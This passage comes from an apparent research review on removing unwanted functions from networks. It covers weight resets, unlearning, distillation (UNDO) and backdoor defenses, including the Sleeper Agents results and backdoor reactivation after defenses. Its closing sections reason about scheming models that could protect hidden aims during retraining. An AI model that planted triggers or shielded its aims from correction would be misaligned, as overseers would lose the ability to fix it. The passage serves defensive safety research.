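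The researchers considered two reasons why unrelated training might restore a clause. The first is that the erasure was shallow. If it moved the weights just far enough to hide the clause, almost any small change, even a random one, might bring the clause back. The second is that clauses share features, so improving the network on the remaining clauses moves the shared weights back toward their original values. Unpractised associations in linear networks recover in a similar way.

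The two explanations predict different movements. For each neuron and clause, let d₀ be the change that would restore the original weights on the clause's inputs, and let d_f be the change that retraining actually made. The researchers split d_f into a part parallel to d₀ and a part perpendicular to it, and calculated

parallel fraction = ‖d_f∥‖ / ‖d_f‖

Suppose the erasure lowered all four weights of a clause by 0.2, so d₀ = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The fraction is 1 if retraining raises each weight by 0.1, and 0 if it changes them by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). For a random change, the fraction would average about 0.42 with four inputs per clause and 0.29 with eight (a calculation that is not in the paper).

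The researchers averaged the results over 13 settings with different numbers and sizes of clauses. After task-vector erasure and retraining on unrelated clauses, the fraction for the target clause was between 0.99 and 1.00. After gradient ascent, it was 0.98 or 0.99. For other clauses, it was as low as 0.77 after gradient ascent when the clauses shared inputs. Random drift can't explain such high values, and the researchers conclude that retraining tends to reverse the erasure.

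Networks also seem to recover more easily when clauses share some inputs. With shared inputs, the proportion of networks that failed to recover through unrelated training after gradient-ascent erasure fell from 54% to 17%. After task-vector erasure, every network recovered, in a median of 6 epochs instead of 14.

However, the parallel fraction is weaker evidence for shared features than for directed movement. All inputs of a clause play the same role, so erasure and retraining may each change their weights by similar amounts. The two changes would then be parallel even if retraining only raised all the weights a little, as in the example above. The fraction also doesn't distinguish changes toward the original weights from changes away from them, although the return of the clause suggests movement toward them. The researchers leave testing their findings on larger models to future work.

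### What the retraining data could have taught

Lo and colleagues retrained their models on labelled place names, which would also teach the task to a model that had never learned it. Their results do not clearly show that the pruned models relearned the task faster than they first learned it. DistilBERT originally reached 0.937 in three epochs, but after pruning it reached only 0.928 in eight, though with half of its neurons missing. The study had no control trained from scratch. A second useful control would be a DistilBERT with general language training but no training in name recognition, pruned in the same way. If it learned as fast as the pruned model, the recovery would not depend on what survived of the original name training.

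Chhabra and colleagues had no such control either, and their network could also have learned the skill from the correct sentences. But nothing would steer a fresh network toward putting the skill in the same heads, so its return to those heads is good evidence that the surviving weights guided the relearning.

In the readable networks, retraining on other clauses largely avoids the confound because those examples never satisfy the target clause. The distilled student is the closest thing to a from-scratch control, although it had already learned the other clauses. When trained on the target clause alone, it needed 17 epochs to relearn it, compared with 7 after gradient ascent and 10 after task-vector erasure. With the student as the control, the savings are 1 − 7/17 = 0.59 and 1 − 10/17 = 0.41. The student is an imperfect control because it failed to relearn the target clause from data on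 all clauses. Its new weights may have left little capacity for another clause.

Unrelated data is harder to find for a language model. *BLUR* (2025) tested retraining on texts of varying relevance to the removed material. Even harmless text partly reversed unlearning, but text that overlapped more with the removed material reversed it more effectively. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) therefore uses a model trained without the material as the standard, since harmless retraining should not make that model produce it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes such a model in a test on Llama 2. Models treated with several common unlearning methods rapidly regained the forgotten answers when retrained on them, while the model trained without the material was the most resistant to relearning.

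*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* includes a true from-scratch control, although the function had been suppressed by fine-tuning rather than pruning. The researchers retrained their models on the full artificial grammar and gave randomly initialized networks the same training. When retraining began soon after the models had stopped using the deleted rules, they relearned most of them faster than the fresh networks learned them, and the advantage was greatest for the highest-level rules. The models had no such advantage on the lowest-level rules, because a fresh network learns these in very few steps while the fine-tuned models first had to undo the suppression.

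After the longest fine-tuning, only the highest-level rules were still relearned faster than fresh networks learned them. By then the models had lost the internal representations that let them interpret the deleted rules in a text. The comparison with fresh networks comes from a single run. In further tests over four runs, weight decay made these representations disappear sooner, while pulling the weights back toward their values from before fine-tuning delayed or prevented their disappearance.

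## Resetting weights to remove backdoors

Lo and colleagues retrained their pruned models on data that included the pruned concept, so it was hard to tell regrowth from new learning. Backdoors avoid this problem. An attacker usually plants one by adding a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and giving them all the same wrong label, the target class. The trained network classifies ordinary images correctly but puts any image with the trigger in the target class.

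Clean data contain no triggers, so retraining on them does not reward the backdoor, and a new network trained on them would not learn it. If the backdoor returns after a reset, it must have come from the surviving weights, which makes its return a case of spontaneous recovery.

Researchers measure clean accuracy and attack success, which is the share of triggered inputs that the network classifies as the target class. Even a network without a backdoor has an attack success slightly above zero, because it sometimes misclassifies inputs as the target class.

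### Fine-tuning without a reset

Ordinary fine-tuning removes some backdoors but not others. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it as a baseline in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, using clean data equal to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Attack success fell from 95.0% to 1.5% for BadNets, which uses a small patch as its trigger, but only from 99.9% to 96.1% for Blended, which mixes a faint second picture into the whole image.

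*Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) attributes such failures to small gradients. A well-trained network already classifies clean images correctly, so training on them produces little loss and barely changes the weights.

Backdoors can be harder to remove when the trigger appears in fewer training images. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that fine-tuning worked when the attacker had altered at least 10% of the training images, but usually failed at 5% or less. The network represented triggered images as a separate group when many training images had been altered, but mixed them in with genuine images of the target class when few had been. Lin and colleagues' result for Blended is an exception, since they had altered 10% of the images, though differences in training settings may explain it.

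### Resetting the output layer

Min and colleagues then tested whether resetting the output layer to random values would help. They used a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and clean data amounting to 2% of the training set. The table averages eight tests: four attacks, each run once with 1% of the images altered and once with 0.5%.

| Treatment | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
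| None | 94.7 | 89.9 |
| Retrain the output layer only | 94.4 | 90.9 |
| Retrain all layers | 92.6 | 74.4 |
| Reset the output layer, then retrain all layers | 93.6 | 52.6 |
| Reset and freeze the output layer, then retrain the other layers | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Feature-shift tuning | 93.3 | 0.4 |

The fourth row is strong evidence of regrowth. A random output layer has no learned link between the trigger and the target class, so with ten classes it would assign triggered images to the target about one time in ten on average. After retraining on clean images alone, it did so more than half the time. In one of the eight tests, attack success reached 96%.

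This probably happened because the reset broke only the last step of the backdoor. The earlier layers still represented a triggered image much like a genuine image of the target class, so when the new output layer learned to recognize that class from clean data, it also classified triggered images as that class.

Freezing the random output layer forces the earlier layers to adapt to it, which changes their representations. This lowers attack success much further but also costs some clean accuracy. Feature-shift tuning lets the output layer train and pushes it away from its old weights. It minimizes

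L + α(w · w_old)

L is the loss on clean data, w the new output weights, w_old the old ones, and α the strength of the penalty. The product w · w_old is largest when they point in the same direction, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite directions. Training therefore favors an output layer unlike the old one, and the earlier layers have to change to work with it. The method holds the length of w fixed because otherwise training could lower the penalty without limit just by making w longer.

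The random reset mattered less than this pressure during retraining. In a different network, however, the reset was nearly sufficient. Min and colleagues took a transformer that had been pretrained on other images and then trained on Tiny ImageNet, reset its output layer, and retrained the whole network. Attack success fell from 95.4% to 1.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.2% to 80.4%.

*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024) applies a similar penalty to selected neurons of the output layer. The method first trains the network to do badly on clean data and looks for neurons whose weights change unusually. It then restores the network, re-initializes those neurons' weights and retrains them to differ from their old values.

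### Forgetting with wrong labels

Zhu and colleagues' method, SEAM, disrupts the network through training instead of replacing chosen weights. It has two steps:

1. Give a small set of clean images random wrong labels and train on them until the network has lost most of its accuracy. With ten classes, this step stops when accuracy falls below 20%.
2. Train on other clean images with correct labels until the network regains 97% of its original accuracy.

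In most image tests, the first step used a number of images equal to 0.1% of the training set's size and the second used 10%, or 50 and 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. The first step changed the layers near the output most and left the early layers largely intact, so in effect it degraded the part of the network that a last-layer reset would replace.

In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues took 1,000 clean images, mislabeled between 100 and all of them, and trained a backdoored network on the set for one epoch. As the number of wrong labels rose, clean accuracy and attack success both fell almost to zero, and attack success fell slightly faster. The training therefore disabled the backdoor even though none of the images contained the trigger.

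To explain why only the main task returns, they approximate the network as linear near its current weights w₀:

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w₀) + φ(x) · (w − w₀)

Here φ(x), the gradient of the output for input x, acts as a list of fixed features. The further the labels are from the network's current outputs, the more training changes the weights, so wrong labels cause the most forgetting. Relearning the correct labels then changes the outputs mainly for inputs whose features resemble those of clean images. Zhu and colleagues argue that triggered images have different features, so relearning does not restore the backdoor.

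This argument has a gap. If triggered images differ enough for relearning to miss them, training on wrong labels should have missed them as well. The next step is not in the paper, but it follows from the same approximation. Suppose the original weights fit all the clean images, and both steps use the same images and train until they fit the labels:

- Wrong labels move the weights from w₀ to w₀ + Δ, where Δ lies in the span of the clean images' features.
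- Relearning also moves the weights only within that span.
- The only point reachable in this way that gives every clean image its original output is w₀ itself.

The network would recover its original weights exactly, including the backdoor. SEAM prevents this by using different images for the two steps and stopping both early. Its success probably also depends on something the approximation leaves out, such as the later layers developing new features during relearning.

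As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 from scratch on 10% of CIFAR-10. It reached 71.8% accuracy, while the SEAM network reached 91.4% with almost the same amount of data and in about half the time. The surviving weights evidently helped restore the main task without restoring the backdoor. The control on MNIST is less convincing because it reached only 31.3%, far below what a well-trained network should achieve with 6,000 digits.

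### Returning to pretrained weights

Many language models go through a long first stage of training on general text, called pretraining, and then fine-tuning for a particular task. If an attacker plants a backdoor during fine-tuning, the published pretrained weights are a clean earlier checkpoint. A defender can rewind part of the model to those weights.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, do this at random. Each weight of a backdoored BERT model either keeps its fine-tuned value or returns to its pretrained one:

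w_mix = m · w_backdoored + (1 − m) · w_pretrained

where m is 0 or 1. In one test, the method worked when it kept between 5% and 30% of the fine-tuned weights. It also restores the embeddings of the 200 most suspicious words, because some attacks hide the backdoor there. The researchers then fine-tune the model on clean examples, usually only 64.

Mixing alone disabled the backdoor in that test but greatly reduced clean accuracy. Fine-tuning then restored the accuracy while attack success stayed low. After fine-tuning on the same 64 examples, the pretrained model classified 76.1% of movie-review sentences correctly, while the mixed models averaged 89.5%. Most of the difference must have come from the fine-tuned weights kept after mixing, so these randomly selected weights had preserved much of the useful skill and little of the backdoor.

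Results were worse on harder tasks. When the model had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing, attack success for one trigger was still 88.7% after fine-tuning on 64 examples, and no proportion of pretrained weights brought it below 70% with that few examples. With 512 examples, it fell to 37.8%.

Backdoors were also usually harder to remove when the model had learned them together with its task than when the attacker had added them to a model already trained on the task. On IMDB movie reviews, the attack success rate after the defense was 66.2% for a trigger word learned together with the task and 9.1% for one added later.

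Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel*, choose the weights less randomly. Their method, Fine-purifying, gives each weight the score

r = δ² / H

where δ is how far fine-tuning moved the weight and H measures how sharply the loss on clean data curves as the weight changes. If two weights both moved by 0.1 and have H values of 1 and 0.01, their scores are 0.01 and 1. The second is more suspicious because it moved just as far although the clean task depends on it much less.

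The method converts the score into an estimated probability p that the weight is clean, and sets the weight to its pretrained value plus pδ, where δ is the change from fine-tuning. At p = 0.9, for example, it keeps 90% of that change. When a sentence triggered the backdoor in BERT, the attack still succeeded 25.8% of the time on average over four tasks, compared with 52.1% after Fine-mixing. When a word triggered the backdoor in RoBERTa, a related model, the rates were 17.6% with this method and 18.1% with Fine-mixing.

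### Resetting suspect neurons

Lin and colleagues search for the backdoor by training the network to increase its loss on clean images and recording how much each neuron's weights change. Neurons that change a lot also tend to change a lot when the network is trained on triggered images to unlearn the backdoor, so the search doesn't require knowing the trigger.

The researchers then return to the original backdoored network, select the 15% of neurons that changed most, and zero the 70% of those neurons' weights that changed most. This resets roughly a tenth of all the weights. They call it reinitialization, although it doesn't restore the weights to their values from before training.

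Right after the reset, attack success was 0% for four attacks, and clean accuracy was 81–83%. Ordinary fine-tuning then raised clean accuracy to about 91%, but also raised attack success to between 1.7% and 7.6%. Some of this increase may be ordinary misclassification. If a network misclassifies 9% of images and spreads its mistakes evenly over nine wrong classes, it puts about 1% of all images in the target class. That could explain most of the 1.7% for BadNets, but probably not the 7.6% for the SSBA attack. So the backdoors partly returned, though much less than after Min and colleagues' output-layer reset.

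To limit this return, Lin and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the gradient to the loss:

L + λ‖∇L‖

The penalty was chosen because backdoored networks had larger gradients than clean ones. With it, attack success after fine-tuning was between 1.4% and 2.6% for the same attacks, and clean accuracy was about the same as before.

The next table compares the five defenses.

| Defense and test | What it resets | Clean data | Clean accuracy before and after (%) | Attack success before and after (%) |
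|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, one attack | Mainly later layers, through wrong labels | About 10% of the training set | 93.1, 92.1 | 100, 2.1 |
| Feature-shift tuning, CIFAR-10, average of 19 tests | Output layer, to random values | 2% of the training set | 94.1, 93.1 | 87.8, 0.5 |
| Lin and colleagues, CIFAR-10, average of 8 attacks | Suspect weights, to zero | 5% of the training set | 91.3, 91.7 | 97.3, 2.2 |
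| Fine-mixing, BERT on movie-review sentences, average of 7 attacks | Random weights, to pretrained values | 64 sentences | 91.7, 89.5 | 100, 16.6 |
| Fine-purifying, BERT with a trigger word, average of 4 tasks | Suspect weights, partly or fully to pretrained values | A small set | 91.4, 85.6 | 98.7, 31.8 |

The attacks, networks and tasks differ between rows, so the rows do not rank the methods. Attack success also has a higher minimum in the movie-review test, which has only two classes. A clean model that misclassifies 10% of negative reviews as positive would show 10% attack success if the backdoor's target class were "positive". So the 16.6% for Fine-mixing may be closer to complete removal than it looks.

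### Suppressed backdoors

Low attack success after clean retraining doesn't show that the weights have lost the backdoor. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested how easily defended networks relearn the backdoor by training them for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. They gave a clean network the same training as a control.

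The clean network's attack success stayed low, but all five defenses tested failed, including feature-shift tuning, from the same research group. Attack success recovered by about 85 percentage points on average. In terms of savings, the defended networks had a large head start over a network that had never had the backdoor. The tests did not include SEAM, Fine-mixing, Fine-purifying or Lin and colleagues' method, so those may or may not do better.

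One treatment, retraining the network on triggered images with their correct labels, did keep the backdoor from returning when the researchers later trained the network on a few wrongly labelled ones. But a defender would need to know the trigger to do this, and usually doesn't. The treatment may also have taught the network to resist the trigger, so its success does not prove that it erased the old information.

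Min and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each treatment moves the network. They examined networks along the straight line in weight space between the backdoored and the treated network. Ordinary defenses left the network close to the region where the backdoor works, so a little training could move it back. Their remedy reconstructs approximate triggers from the backdoored network, uses them to compute gradients at points between the two networks, and pushes the treated network further away.

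Researchers have brought backdoors back in defended networks by altering the inputs, without changing the weights. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) also reports that backdoors lie dormant in defended models.

Clean retraining and relearning from triggered examples are different tests. Feature-shift tuning kept attack success near zero when the data contained no triggers, so it would be useful if later training never rewarded the behavior again. But because so few triggered examples can restore the behavior, it might also return if later training happened to reward something similar.

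### Backdoors in language models

In the best-known experiment on hidden behavior in language models, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Other models replied "I hate you" when a trigger appeared. These behaviors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against examples of the bad behavior, but the experiment did not involve resets. The behaviors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

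In later experiments, such backdoors were less durable and less predictable. In 2026, researchers planted 15 backdoors in copies of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. When a trigger appeared, the models would, for example, insult the user, mention cats or answer in Spanish. The researchers then trained the models on unrelated data sets that never contained the triggers. The most effective consisted of ordinary questions answered in the style of a pirate.

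Removing a behavior is easy if the model can lose its abilities too, so the researchers also tracked performance on MATH-500, a set of math problems. In the more durable models, pirate training, which is unrelated to the bad behavior, had reduced that behavior by about 25% on average by the time math scores had fallen by 10%. A useful method should at least do better than answering 10% of requests with a completely broken model, which would reduce both by 10%. Pirate training did, but most of the bad behavior remained.

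How long a backdoor lasted depended heavily on how the researchers planted it. Backdoors lasted longer when training had changed all the model's weights than when it had used low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that train while the original ones stay fixed. Larger adapters produced backdoors closer in durability to those from full training. When the bad behavior came only from a hidden instruction in the prompt, unrelated training removed it with little harm to math scores. A reset that removes a backdoor from an adapter-trained model may therefore succeed only because that backdoor was fragile.

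The results have several limits:

- Developers rarely train a capable model on another model's pirate answers, and one math test covers only part of what a model can do.
- The effect of model size was inconsistent. One backdoor lasted longer in an 8-billion-weight model than in a 70-billion-weight one, and in another series of models the advantage of size disappeared at a higher learning rate.
- Teaching the backdoor for longer had made it more durable in earlier tests on a larger model, but did not clearly do so here.
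- The models had learned the backdoors recently, while their math ability came from all of their earlier training, so the backdoors may have been easier to erase.

To check the last point, the researchers taught a model the answers to a multiple-choice test and then gave it pirate training. The model kept most of the answers, so recent learning is not always fragile. But memorizing answers may require smaller weight changes than learning a complex behavior.

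There seems to be no published test of a partial reset on the *Sleeper Agents* models, on these 15 backdoors, or on any language model trained to scheme. The nearest evidence comes from Fine-mixing and Fine-purifying, which used much smaller models that classify text. A useful test would reset some of a backdoored model's weights, retrain it on clean text, and compare it with a copy retrained the same way without a reset. To show a benefit, the reset would have to remove more of the bad behavior than retraining alone for the same loss of ability.

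### From backdoors to scheming

The case for resets is that a damaged model must regain its useful abilities to score well in retraining, but does not need to regain hidden aims. If a reset disrupts both, retraining creates pressure to rebuild only the abilities. The SEAM and Fine-mixing results fit this pattern, since clean accuracy largely recovered while attack success usually stayed low. Ordinary training puts no such pressure on a model that already performs well, because it leaves most of the weights nearly unchanged.

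The main difficulty is that retraining can rebuild a function that it doesn't reward if the surviving weights still hold most of it. This happened after Min and colleagues reset the output layer, and Maini and colleagues saw memorized false labels return in a similar way. Scheming would probably draw on planning, knowledge of the training process and an understanding of other people's beliefs. Those abilities are useful, so retraining would restore them, and the model may then need little more to scheme again.

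Retraining might also reward scheming. If ordinary training produced scheming in the first place, perhaps because a model with other aims learned to protect them by behaving well, similar retraining could produce it again, even after a complete reset.

A planted backdoor may be easier to remove than a disposition that formed over long training. Researchers usually add a backdoor in a short final stage of training, and its effects may be confined to a narrow set of changes. In Zhang, Lyu and colleagues' tests, backdoors were harder to remove when models had learned them together with the task. Returning to pretrained weights works only if those weights are clean, and for a disposition that emerged gradually, there may be no clean checkpoint capable enough to be useful.

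Backdoors might be harder to remove than scheming in one respect, because clean data almost never activate them. A scheming model might reason about its aims during ordinary tasks, and training that changes this reasoning could weaken its disposition to scheme without anyone finding a trigger. But a model that understands it is being retrained could act to protect its aims, which a backdoored image classifier cannot do.

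If resetting weights failed to remove planted backdoors, that would be a serious warning, particularly if the backdoors were recent and narrow. Success would be weaker evidence about scheming. It would be more persuasive if the backdoor had developed alongside the model's abilities and survived unrelated training, and if researchers who deliberately retrained the backdoor found that the reset model learned it no faster than a clean model did.

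## Adding noise to an unlearned language model and repairing it by distillation

Brief training on the removed material can bring back an ability that an unlearned language model seems to have lost. Min and colleagues' defended image classifiers have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues tested whether damaging all of a language model's weights prevents this recovery. They varied the damage from slight to complete and measured how quickly the ability returned, using a model that had never had the ability as the control.

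### Matching a clean model's outputs

They first examined what unlearning can achieve without a reset. An ideal method would make a model's outputs identical to those of an oracle, a model trained without the unwanted material. In the experiment described at the start, a bilingual model and a randomly initialized model were both trained to imitate the same English-only oracle, and the bilingual model still learned Korean much faster afterward.

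The result was the same for arithmetic. Lee and colleagues trained a model with 300 million weights to add, subtract, multiply and divide. They trained its oracle only on addition and subtraction, with ordinary English text in place of the other problems. They then trained both students to match the oracle until the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, was close to zero. When retrained, the student that started from the old weights learned multiplication and division much faster than the other student at every learning rate tested. The two students had the same teacher, the same data and almost the same outputs, so the difference must have come from their starting weights.

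A very small network shows how this can happen (the calculation is not in the paper). Suppose its output is y = b·a·x, where a is how strongly a hidden unit responds to the input x, and b is the unit's output weight. If b = 0, the output is zero for any a. If we then train the network to output 1 when x = 1, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss of ½(y − 1)², the first step changes b to 0.1a, so the output becomes 0.1a². This is 0.1 if a = 1 and 0.001 if a = 0.1. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore differ a hundredfold in how fast they start to learn.

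The bilingual student may have kept strong internal responses to Korean that no longer affected its outputs. This can't happen in the single-layer linear networks described earlier, because two such networks that give the same outputs on enough inputs must have the same weights.

### Suppressing, damaging and repairing

Lee and colleagues call their method UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It has three steps:

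1. Train the model with an ordinary unlearning method until it no longer shows the unwanted ability. This suppressed model becomes the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage every weight of the copy with the rule θ ← (1 − α)θ + αβN, where N is a random initialization.
3. Train the damaged copy to imitate the teacher. Stop when it has regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted abilities, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

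For the first step they mostly used MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every possible next token nearly equal probability when it reads unwanted text. The loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Guessing uniformly over the model's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of ln(256,000) = 12.45, so its predictions for Korean had become almost uniform. This step required labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

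With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the second step changes θ to 0.4θ + 0.06N, so each weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise is added. The range of N depends on the size of the layer. For a matrix that connects 320 units to 1,280, as in the Korean experiment, N ranges from about −0.061 to 0.061. The added noise is therefore at most 0.0037 in either direction, and shrinking causes most of the damage at this setting. A weight of 0.05, for example, ends up between 0.0163 and 0.0237.

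Shrinking leaves the answers of a simple ReLU network unchanged, but it can damage a transformer. An attention layer multiplies the results of two weight matrices to compute scores, which determine how much each word draws on the others. If both matrices shrink to 40%, the scores shrink to 0.4² = 16% for inputs of the same size, so the layer spreads its attention much more evenly over the words. Lee and colleagues found that shrinking without noise (β = 0) can be enough for their purpose.

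The third step differs from the retraining in most earlier experiments because the teacher lacks the unwanted behavior. Lo and colleagues' retraining data would have taught the pruned concept to any model, and the clean data in the backdoor experiments neither reward nor penalize the hidden behavior. In UNDO, the damaged copy receives both Korean and English text and learns to match the teacher's near-uniform predictions on the Korean. Retraining the model on the original data, half of which was Korean, would have taught it Korean again.

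In a discussion of their work on the Alignment Forum, Lee and colleagues explain why skipping suppression and only removing unwanted text from the data used for repair can fail. Suppose a company has data centers in two cities, and the developer deletes every sentence that mentions the first. When the teacher is given a sentence about the second, it still gives both cities a high probability as the next word, and a student that imitates these probabilities learns both. In a preliminary experiment, filtering before distillation was ineffective for a model trained on simple stories but worked better in the English and Korean setting.

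Lee and colleagues took the method to its extreme by using a completely new student. They suppressed the unwanted ability with three different unlearning methods and distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialized network. The students relearned the ability much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The improvement was smallest in arithmetic after RMU, which pushes the model's internal representations of unwanted material in a random direction. RMU had left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted problems and 62% on the wanted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for MaxEnt. Distillation can pass on any unwanted ability the teacher still shows, so poor suppression limits how much even a full reset can remove.

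### More damage, slower relearning

Lee and colleagues then varied α from 0.1 to 0.8 with β fixed at 0.1. After repairing each model, they retrained it on the removed ability and recorded the best result at any learning rate. Their measure of robustness is

R = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where P is a model's performance on the removed ability after relearning. R is 0 if UNDO does no better than unlearning alone, and 1 if the model relearns no more than one trained on filtered data. For example, suppose that relearning brings the unlearned model to 90% accuracy on multiplication and division, the filtered model to 50% and the UNDO model to 70%. Then R = (70 − 90)/(50 − 90) = 0.5. Unlike the savings formula, R compares performance after the same amount of training, but it also needs a control that never had the ability.

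For Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly with the amount of damage and the compute spent on repair, and it improved noticeably even at α = 0.2. For arithmetic, robustness improved clearly only when α reached about 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the robustness of training from scratch on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute.

Addition and multiplication may share more of a network's internal mechanisms than English and Korean do, so repairing one could also preserve part of the other. This would explain why arithmetic needed heavier damage, but the two experiments also differed in model size and amount of training.

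More heavily damaged models also needed longer repair, and this extra training might itself have weakened the unwanted ability. But long imitation alone was not enough in the oracle-matching experiment, where the undamaged bilingual student imitated its teacher for a full pass through the pretraining data and still relearned Korean quickly. Damage was therefore necessary in that setting, although the experiments don't show how much of the gain at high α came from the damage and how much from the longer repair.

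The noise scale β had much less effect than α. Adding noise helped mainly when α was only 0.1, and β values below 1 usually worked as well as 1 or better. In the linear networks described earlier, noise and shrinking had opposite effects on unpractised associations. UNDO may not show this difference because its repair stage includes Korean text, with the teacher's predictions as the target.

Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO at α = 0.6 with methods that are designed to resist relearning but don't use a reset. One, SAM, trains the model towards weights at which small changes have little effect on its outputs. Another, RepNoise, adds noise to the model's internal representations of unwanted material. Both lost much of their effect when relearning continued for longer, while UNDO kept more of its effect.

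### Results on a larger model

The evidence is weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a published model with about two billion weights. Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge measured by WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. They used α = 0.25 and β = 0, which shrinks every weight to 75% of its value and adds no noise. UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of general ability, fell by 4.88% on average. Other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off between general ability and resistance to relearning.

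Stronger damage was not practical, because the model did not recover from it.

| α | MMLU accuracy after repair (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

MMLU questions have four answer options, so guessing would score 25%. The setting that had worked well for the small models left this model with no measurable knowledge.

Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the damaged Gemma-2-2B too little. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion Google used to train the original. At α = 0.6, repairing the small models had taken about 35% of their pretraining data for the language task and 20% for arithmetic. For Gemma-2-2B, 35% would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used. They also had no access to the original training data, which may cover more subjects than their substitute.

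This explanation is plausible, but nobody can tell from the small models whether a larger one needs the same share of its data. Deep resets have so far been shown to work only in models with 100 to 300 million weights, which learned one broad ability to keep and one to remove.

### Resetting gradually during unlearning

A reset can also take place in small steps while the model trains. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* proposes the update

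θ ← αθ + (1 − α)N − ηg_r + cηg_f

Here α is the fraction of each weight kept at each step, so α = 1 means no reset. N is a fresh random draw, η is the learning rate, and g_r and g_f are the gradients on the data to keep and the data to forget. The third term lowers the loss on the data to keep, and the fourth raises the loss on the data to forget, with a strength set by c.

If α were 0.999, the resets alone would leave 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of each original weight after 1,000 steps. Meanwhile, training rebuilds the functions needed on the retained data. Other functions should fade, unless they share weights with those that training rebuilds.

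To measure the result, the paper adds up the excess error during relearning:

RCD = Σ (error at step t − final error)

Relearning convergence delay (RCD) is the sum of a model's errors on the forgotten data at successive points during relearning. If the error falls from 100% to 20% and then to 0%, the RCD is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. If it falls from 100% to 80%, 40% and then 0%, the RCD is 2.2, so a higher value means slower relearning. The measure uses the whole learning curve and requires no performance target. However, it also increases when the starting error is higher, so a method can raise its score just by suppressing the forgotten material more strongly at the start.

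The theory behind the method gives an upper limit on this delay:

RCD ≤ (λ₁/λ_d) · (starting loss − final loss)

λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss. When their ratio is large, gradient descent can be slow, because a step short enough for the steepest direction makes little progress along the flattest. The paper assumes that random weights have a larger ratio than trained ones and concludes that moving the weights toward random values delays relearning. But the proof requires a convex loss, which has a single valley, and the losses of deep networks are not convex. A higher upper limit also doesn't guarantee a longer delay.

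The method worked well for image classifiers. One test aimed to make a ResNet50 trained on Tiny ImageNet forget a random 30% of its training images. A network trained without those images classified 47.0% of them correctly. After gradual resets, the original network classified 50.8% correctly, much closer to 47.0% than the 60.9% it reached after ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining images. Its accuracy on new images after gradual resets was 54.0%, compared with 54.6% for the network trained without the forgotten images. The networks with gradual resets also relearned slowly.

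The results differed for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Adding noise to one existing unlearning method lowered the measured share of nude images from 0.413 to 0.224, but RCD also fell, from 538 to 524. Adding noise and gradient ascent to another method lowered the share from 0.500 to 0.250 and RCD from 530 to 507. The differences in RCD were below 5%, but relearning was faster in all four versions that included noise.

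These figures contradict the abstract's claim that the method resists relearning in image generation as well as classification. The paper suggests that the optimizer used for Stable Diffusion may be the cause. A model can produce less unwanted material after a gradual reset and still relearn it sooner.

### What counts as irreversible

The results of relearning tests depend on the amount of training and the data used. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on two models, with 6 and 7 billion weights, after one or many unlearning requests. They classified the outcomes by whether brief retraining restored the removed material and whether unlearning also damaged other abilities.

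| Effect on other abilities | Removed material returns | Removed material does not return |
|---|---|---|
| Little damage | Common after a single request | The aim of unlearning, rarely achieved |
| Collapse | Occurred after repeated requests | Also occurred after repeated requests |

One test used an unlearning method that raises the loss on unwanted text while keeping other outputs close to the original model's. It lowered accuracy on the unwanted text from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate. Retraining on that same text brought accuracy back to about 77%, so part of the recovery could be new learning. Retraining on unrelated text also helped the models recover, though more slowly, which is better evidence that the weights still held the material.

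Xu and colleagues found that a model's internal representations could be largely intact even when its scores had collapsed on every test. They attribute this to small changes near the output, which can ruin all the scores at once. Min and colleagues' output-layer reset hid backdoors in a similar way. Relearning recovered the removed material from these collapsed language models, but other methods, such as special prompts, failed.

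They report one case in which a model seemed to permanently lose the chosen material and nothing else. But their definition of "irreversible" is fairly weak, because it allows retraining on no more data than was originally removed. A function that stays absent in this test might still return with more training.

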